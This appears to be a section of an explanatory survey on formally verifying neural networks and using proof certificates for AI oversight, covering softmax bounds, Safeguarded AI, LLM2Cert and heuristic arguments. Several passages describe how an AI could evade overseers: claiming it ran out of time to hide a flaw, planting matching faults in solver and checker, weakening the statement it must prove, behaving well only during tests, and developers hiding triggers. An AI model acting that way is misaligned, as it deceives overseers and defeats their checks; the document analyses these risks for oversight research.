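| Vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | changes of 1/255 per pixel | the image keeps its label |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | vector shifts within a radius of 0.002 | the next token stays the same |

Someone overseeing a frontier model wants to know whether it will deceive its users, help with an attack or evade its monitors. None of the properties in the table addresses this. They describe whether an output is stable, and a harmful output can be stable too. For example, a model that gives the same deceptive answer however a user words the question would pass a robustness test.

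### Attention and softmax

A transformer's attention layers use a function called softmax to convert the scores of the positions in a text into weights. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so the weights add up to 1. As *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) explains, a solver for linear arithmetic can't represent these exponentials and divisions exactly. The same is true of layer normalization, which rescales a layer's values by their spread. The VNN-COMP transformers instead use batch normalization, which is a fixed linear formula after training.

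Verifiers therefore use bounds on softmax that can be loose. Suppose a text has two positions with scores between −1 and 1. Each softmax weight then lies between 0.12 and 0.88. If both positions carry the value 1, the output is exactly 1, because the weights sum to 1. But a method that bounds each weight separately gives a range of 0.24 to 1.76 for the output.

In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) used tighter bounds to prove many robustness properties that existing methods could not, and their advantage grew with the depth of the network. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* checks how loose its bounds are by attacking the same network. The network's true tolerance lies between the largest change the verifier can certify and the smallest change with which the attack succeeds. A wide gap means that the bounds are loose, the attack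 is weak, or both.

### Words and length

The smallest possible change to a text is one character, whereas an image can change by a tiny amount. Ten GPT-2 tokens can form about 10⁴⁷ texts, and *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that the number grows exponentially with length, so no program can check them all. Covering the possible words with a continuous set of vectors makes the problem manageable, but it brings back the false counterexamples seen with safeNLP.

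Inserting or deleting a word is harder for a verifier to handle than replacing one, because it shifts the position of every later word, and a transformer's calculations depend on position. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2024), in *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN*, built a verifier for insertions and deletions. Earlier methods worked only for changes that preserve the text's length, such as swapping a word for a synonym, or only on older models that read text step by step.

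Two other approaches offer weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) extracts the circuit responsible for one task and uses a solver to verify claims about it, but only for a finite list of inputs and a limited choice of output tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* proposes using samples of a model's output to test whether the model behaves much like a simpler machine that researchers could analyze. The test needs no access to the weights, so it would suit an outside auditor. However, its result holds only with a chosen confidence level and up to a chosen error, so it could miss a rare but important behavior.

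### Long answers

A language model produces an answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. A proof about the next token therefore covers only the first token of an answer. To prove that a 500-token answer stays the same, a verifier would need to prove 500 properties, each assuming that the earlier tokens did not change. If it succeeded on 99% of tokens and the failures were independent, it could prove fewer than one answer in a hundred. Most chatbots also pick tokens partly at random, so even a complete proof about the highest-scoring tokens wouldn't guarantee which answer a user sees.

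The dosing controller also runs indefinitely, but its concentration captures everything that matters for the next step. If the concentration is below the limit now, the property guarantees that it stays below the limit later. Nobody has found a comparable quantity for a conversation. A conversation can start harmlessly and become harmful later, and an agent that runs programs or searches the web also receives new text that its developers did not choose.

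### No formula for deception

Even a perfect verifier would need a precise property to check. Some rules about text are easy to write down, such as one that forbids a particular token from ever getting the highest score. But a model can word dangerous instructions in many different ways, and whether they are dangerous depends on facts about chemistry or computer security that aren't in the text.

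Deception is even harder, because it depends on what the model represents as true and what it is trying to make the user believe. The same false sentence could be a lie or an honest mistake. A property that distinguished the two would have to refer to the model's internal calculations, and researchers don't yet have a reliable way to read beliefs or intentions from those.

One workaround would be to train a second network to score how harmful or deceptive an answer is, and then to verify the two networks together, much as the taxiing benchmark joins a controller to an image generator. This would give the solver a precise property to check, that the score never exceeds some threshold. But a harmful answer would still satisfy that property if the second network gave it a low score.

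## Arguments: certificates as a tool of AI oversight

A certificate lets an overseer accept a proof without trusting its source, which could be a company with a commercial interest in the result, a buggy program or an AI system working against its users. Several researchers have based plans for controlling advanced AI on this idea. However, a certificate doesn't show that the proven property captures deception or any other harm.

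### The argument from cheap checking

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, compare a proof to a needle in a haystack, which is much harder to find than to recognize. They note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof, so people need to understand only the checker. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that the prover's abilities don't matter, because even the most intelligent AI can't prove a false statement.

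In the experiments on neural networks, checking was not always faster than solving, and the formally verified checker in Imandra took longer than Marabou. But certificates reliably reduce how much software an overseer has to trust, because a small checker is far easier to prove correct than a whole verifier.

An AI that wants to hide a flaw can't forge a certificate, but it can claim that it looked for one and ran out of time, so an overseer who receives no certificate learns little about whether the property holds.

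### From proof-carrying code to Safeguarded AI

In the 1990s the computer scientist George Necula proposed proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that it follows the rules of the machine that will run it. The machine checks the proof first, so it doesn't matter who wrote the program. Early applications covered modest rules such as type safety, which prevents errors such as treating text as a memory address.

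Komendantskaya extends the idea to programs that contain a neural network. In her example, a network controls the brakes of a car that is catching up with the car ahead. If the gap is closing at 20 meters per second and the brakes slow the car by 5 meters per second every second, the car needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 meters to stop. A solver proves that the network brakes hard enough, and a theorem prover shows that a car braking this hard never hits the one in front. The network works with numbers scaled to lie between −1 and 1, so someone also has to prove that the property proved by the solver still holds after conversion to meters and seconds, which is easy to overlook.

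Tegmark and Omohundro want many kinds of machines, including DNA synthesizers, drones and AI chips, to act only after checking a proof that the action complies with their rules. In their example, terrorists use AI to design and release a virus. The design software, the chips running it, the synthesizer and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the attack could fail at any stage.

Dalrymple and 16 colleagues, including Clark Barrett, one of the creators of Reluplex, call their version guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts: a world model that describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows that the AI meets the specification according to the model.

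| | Image classifier | Vancomycin controller |
|---|---|---|
| World model | none | equations for how the body absorbs and clears the drug |
| Specification | the label stays the same | the concentration stays below the limit |
| Verifier | a neural network verifier | Marabou for the network, Rocq for the rest |

Without a world model, a proof covers the network's outputs but not their consequences. Most existing certificates for neural networks cover only outputs.

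The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is a £59 million program at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), described in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The program began in 2024, with Dalrymple as its first director, and aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Its founders hoped this would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks such guarantees.

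The program has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he stopped a planned effort to train specialized AI systems because he expected general models to acquire the same abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this into tools for writing and checking proofs. It later dropped a planned round of funding for physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. In *Safeguarded AI*, the program's revised plan of May 2026, Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds a political reason: timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

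The program now aims to let large groups of AI agents produce software that comes with proofs. ARIA has offered funding to teams that build verified security components and to teams that attack them, and it reviews further applications quarterly. The program ends in late 2027. Its focus has thus moved from controlling AI systems to protecting other systems from attacks that AI makes easier. Ammann cites the precedent of an American military program in which formally verified software, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks on real machines, one of them a helicopter with people aboard.

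### When a developer hands over a certificate

If a developer gives an auditor a certificate for a network, the auditor no longer has to trust the developer's verifier, but still has to trust the rest of the trusted base. The auditor can control much of that base by choosing the property and using independent software to generate the constraints from the weights. If the developer chooses the properties, it can submit certificates only for the ones that hold.

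The auditor must also make sure that the audited weights are the deployed ones. Ammann treats this as an open problem, because people who did not produce a proof need good reason to believe that it concerns the system in question. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes, can identify the audited file. But users of an online service see only its answers, which don't reveal which file produced them. The auditor would have to inspect the servers or rely on hardware that reports the hash of whatever it has loaded, and therefore also trust the hardware's maker.

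The audited and deployed weights can also differ for innocent reasons. Developers often round a network's weights to fewer digits before release to save memory, and a certificate for the original weights doesn't cover the rounded ones. It also doesn't cover weights changed by retraining.

Even the right file can be ambiguous about what the network computes. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that verifiers analyze a translation of the network into the ONNX format, which has no formal definition of what its operations compute. They found that the documentation for convolution, the main operation in many image classifiers, said only that it takes an input and a filter "and computes the output".

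Some developers will refuse to share their weights at all. Zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could in principle let a developer show that it holds a valid certificate for a network with a given hash. Ammann lists these proofs among the techniques that researchers still need to adapt for this purpose.

### When an AI writes the verifier

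Vibecheck, written mostly by an AI model, had no recorded errors at VNN-COMP 2026, but the competition can miss false UNSAT answers. Without certificates, an overseer has to trust code that few people have read closely.

Komendantskaya argues that certificates remove that need only if the checker is much simpler than the solver and its code comes with strong guarantees of correctness. If both are true, it makes no difference whether a person or an AI wrote the verifier.

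It can still matter who wrote the checker. If the same AI writes the solver and the checker, it may misread a file format the same way in both, and a deceptive AI could deliberately put matching faults in both. The overseer should therefore get the checker and the parser from a different source, or require a proof that they are correct.

Dalrymple sees a further benefit for AI companies in training models to write verified code, because a proof checker is much harder to game than a set of tests. A model can pass the tests with code that fails in cases they don't cover, but a proof has to cover every case. The model could still cheat by weakening the statement it has to prove, so someone else has to choose the statement.

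### When an AI proposes a certificate

*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with this safeguard. A language model proposes a reason why a machine is stable or safe, and SMT solvers and the proof assistant Lean check it. The machines are described by equations of motion and are not neural networks.

In one of their examples, the machine's state is a point (x₁, x₂). It starts within 0.6 of the origin, and the unsafe states form a disk of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The language model proposed a rule for the controls and the function

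B = 1 − x₁² − x₂²,

which is positive inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin and negative outside it. Such a function is called a barrier certificate. It proves safety if four conditions hold:

- The controls stay within their limits.
- B is at least 0 at every starting state.
- B is negative at every unsafe state.
- B is increasing whenever the state is on the circle, so the machine always turns back inside.

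SMT solvers proved the first three. The last involves a cosine, and the only solver that could handle it timed out after 30 seconds. The language model then wrote proofs in Lean, which accepted the third. That proof shows that B increases at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the circle.

LLM2Cert verified 81 of 105 machines. With only one proposal per machine and no feedback, it would have verified 63. The system rejects any Lean proof that has gaps or adds assumptions, and the language model can't change the conditions. Other tools had verified 19 of the machines under relaxed conditions, for example by ignoring states close to the resting point, but only 11 of those results still held when Cao and colleagues restored the original conditions.

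An overseer has to trust the solvers, though not the language model. The 81 results depend on 296 conditions, and for 253 of them the only evidence is that a solver returned UNSAT. For 52 of the machines, Lean checked none of the conditions specific to that machine. Philipp found soundness defects in five solvers, which is a reason to want more evidence than a solver's answer. In a separate test, Cao and colleagues used Lean for every condition and still verified 64 of the 81 certificates. This took around ten minutes per machine, compared with a few seconds for the solvers, which is a modest delay for an overseer who needs to be sure.

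The overseer also has to trust Lean's core program, the translation of each machine into conditions, and the equations. The equations may not describe a real machine accurately, or the machine may run a different controller from the one in the proof.

### A valid proof of the wrong property

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge how hard it would be to specify that a chatbot never lies or gives harmful advice. Developers could use a measurable proxy for harm, but a proxy that tracks harm in ordinary situations may stop doing so once a capable system optimizes for it.

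They reply that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the system should do, so the difficulty isn't specific to theirs. AI could also help by suggesting specifications, criticizing them and finding cases where two versions conflict. It can also be easier to specify a whole system than one of its parts. For a self-driving car, a collision is easier to define than the correct recognition of every object on the road.

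The claim that other approaches share the problem is only partly convincing, because a human tester may notice a harm that nobody thought to write down, while a solver checks only the written property. A better answer is to begin with systems that have simple rules. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest several, including a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials and a DNA synthesizer that can't make certain pathogens. This narrows the claim, and even simple rules can miss something. A list of forbidden DNA sequences, for instance, might omit a dangerous variant.

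Ammann expects the problem to become more prominent as AI takes over proving, because what people still have to trust will mostly be the specifications and assumptions. ARIA's program therefore includes work on tools that show people the edge cases and hidden assumptions in a specification. It also covers how the people affected by a system should help decide which risks are acceptable.

### A wrong model of the world

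Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. He adds that even with such rules, it would be very difficult to get data accurate enough to prove strong guarantees about AI in the real world. He finds it puzzling that leading advocates of formal verification have mostly dismissed limits that engineers have understood for decades.

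Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, this bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. The guarantee then accounts for errors in the model, but it is worth little for a long-running system unless the model is extremely accurate.

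They propose modeling people, whose behavior is especially hard to predict, by allowing any behavior within a stated range and requiring the system to be safe for all of it. Dickson's objection then becomes a question of how wide the range should be. A wider range is more realistic but leaves fewer provable properties.

They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a plan has to work only once and the AI can adjust it along the way, while a guarantee has to cover everything that could happen.

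Their most persuasive point is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The crosswind proof, for example, assumes that the wind changes by at most 1 per step. An engineer can compare this number with weather records, and the car can monitor the wind and switch to a backup controller if the assumption fails. Assumptions implicit in a network's training data are much harder to find and dispute.

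In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) takes a position between the two sides. He likes formal verification and wants it as part of a portfolio of methods, but thinks many papers substantially overclaim. The full title of Tegmark and Omohundro's paper calls provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI", which goes well beyond the evidence so far.

### Frontier models are out of reach

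Verifiers can't yet prove useful safety properties of large language models, partly because their bounds are loose and the texts are long, and partly because nobody can write the properties down. Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect this to change soon. They consider the inner workings of language models far too messy to verify easily, and predict that powerful systems with proofs will generally be programs rather than neural networks. Neural networks would discover the algorithms, write the programs and find the proofs, and people would deploy the programs.

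In one of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples, a language model translates a program from C into Rust, and a verifier proves that the two versions do the same thing. People could then rely on the translation without having to understand or trust the language model.

This approach suits tasks whose results have a precise definition of correctness, which excludes conversations, most advice and agents that act on the open internet. If a network can do something that nobody knows how to program, replacing it with ordinary code requires extracting that ability first. Tegmark and Omohundro hope that automated mechanistic interpretability will do this. The compact proofs by Gross and colleagues are some of the closest evidence, but they covered only tiny transformers, and even there noise in the weights weakened the results.

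### Estimates in place of proofs

A developer could also test a system thoroughly and report how often it fails. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver having to step in. Its failure rate is then probably below one per million miles, if conditions stay the same. But conditions may change, because people might drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them. An AI system that can recognize a test could also behave well only during tests.

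The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, has looked for something between testing and proof. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), its researchers Christiano, Neyman and Xu study heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity by assuming that its parts are unrelated until someone points out a connection. Suppose a calculation adds up 100 errors, each either +1 or −1. If nothing else is known about the errors, a proof has to allow for a total as far from zero as 100. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the total is typically around 10 away from zero, and it is more than 40 away less than once in 10,000 times. Gross and colleagues could not use this kind of cancellation in their proofs.

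Heuristic arguments might therefore work for networks that are too large or too noisy for proofs. But the estimate can change whenever someone points out a new connection, and no checker can confirm that none are missing. A developer who has hidden a trigger in a network knows of such a connection and has a strong reason not to mention it. An estimate may be more useful than a proof of some narrow property when the overseer trusts the developer but worries about accidents, though it is a poor substitute for a certificate if the developer might be dishonest.

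The method is also at an early stage. The 2022 paper left a general procedure for making such estimates as an open problem.

### What cheaper proofs change

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that the two really hard steps in their plan were writing verified code and proving it correct. People had managed both for seL4, but only with enormous effort. AI has since made formal proof much less work. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents working under one researcher wrote it in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026). Mathematicians had proved the theorem on paper in the 1990s, but the proof was long and hard to put into a form that a computer could check.

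Several weaknesses in neural network certificates exist because this kind of labor is scarce. The verified checker in Imandra doesn't support lemmas about ReLUs, Rocq can't yet check Marabou's certificates, and no theorem connects the weight file to the equations that existing checkers read. AI agents could plausibly fill these gaps soon.

Making proofs easier to find would do less to reduce the size of certificates. Unless NP equals coNP, some true properties of ReLU networks have no short certificate, however capable the prover is. AI may find shorter proofs for particular networks, as Gross and colleagues did by studying how their networks worked, but no one has shown that this is possible for large networks.

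Someone still has to check that the agents proved the right statement. This is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, because the theorem fits on one line: if n is a whole number greater than 2, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a robustness property that also takes one line of mathematics but runs to a couple of thousand lines in the original VNN-LIB format. A person reading those lines could easily miss a wrong number.

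### Whether anyone requires certificates

No major AI law, company safety framework or established audit scheme appears to require a machine-checkable proof about a neural network. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to have technical documentation and an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and developers can use tests as evidence of both. Leading AI companies' safety frameworks rely mainly on safeguards, expert judgment and tests for dangerous capabilities.

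Aviation comes closer with DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the industry's software standards that lets manufacturers submit formal proofs in place of some tests. The supplement doesn't require proofs, and it was written for conventional software.

Tegmark and Omohundro propose a much stricter rule, modeled on the approval of new drugs. Before deploying a potentially harmful AI system, a company would have to prove that the system meets agreed safety standards. Makers of powerful chips would have to build hardware that won't run any program without such a proof. If a government adopted this rule now, it would in effect ban large language models, since nobody can produce the proofs.

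A regulator could more realistically ask for certificates for small networks with precise properties, such as those in aircraft or medical devices. Few tools could meet even this demand, because the fastest verifiers don't write detailed proofs. The field's competition doesn't require them either, and Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs for UNSAT answers as a longer-term goal. Ammann points out that a proof is valuable only if other parties will act on it. If regulators accepted certificates as evidence, the makers of fast verifiers would have a reason to produce them.
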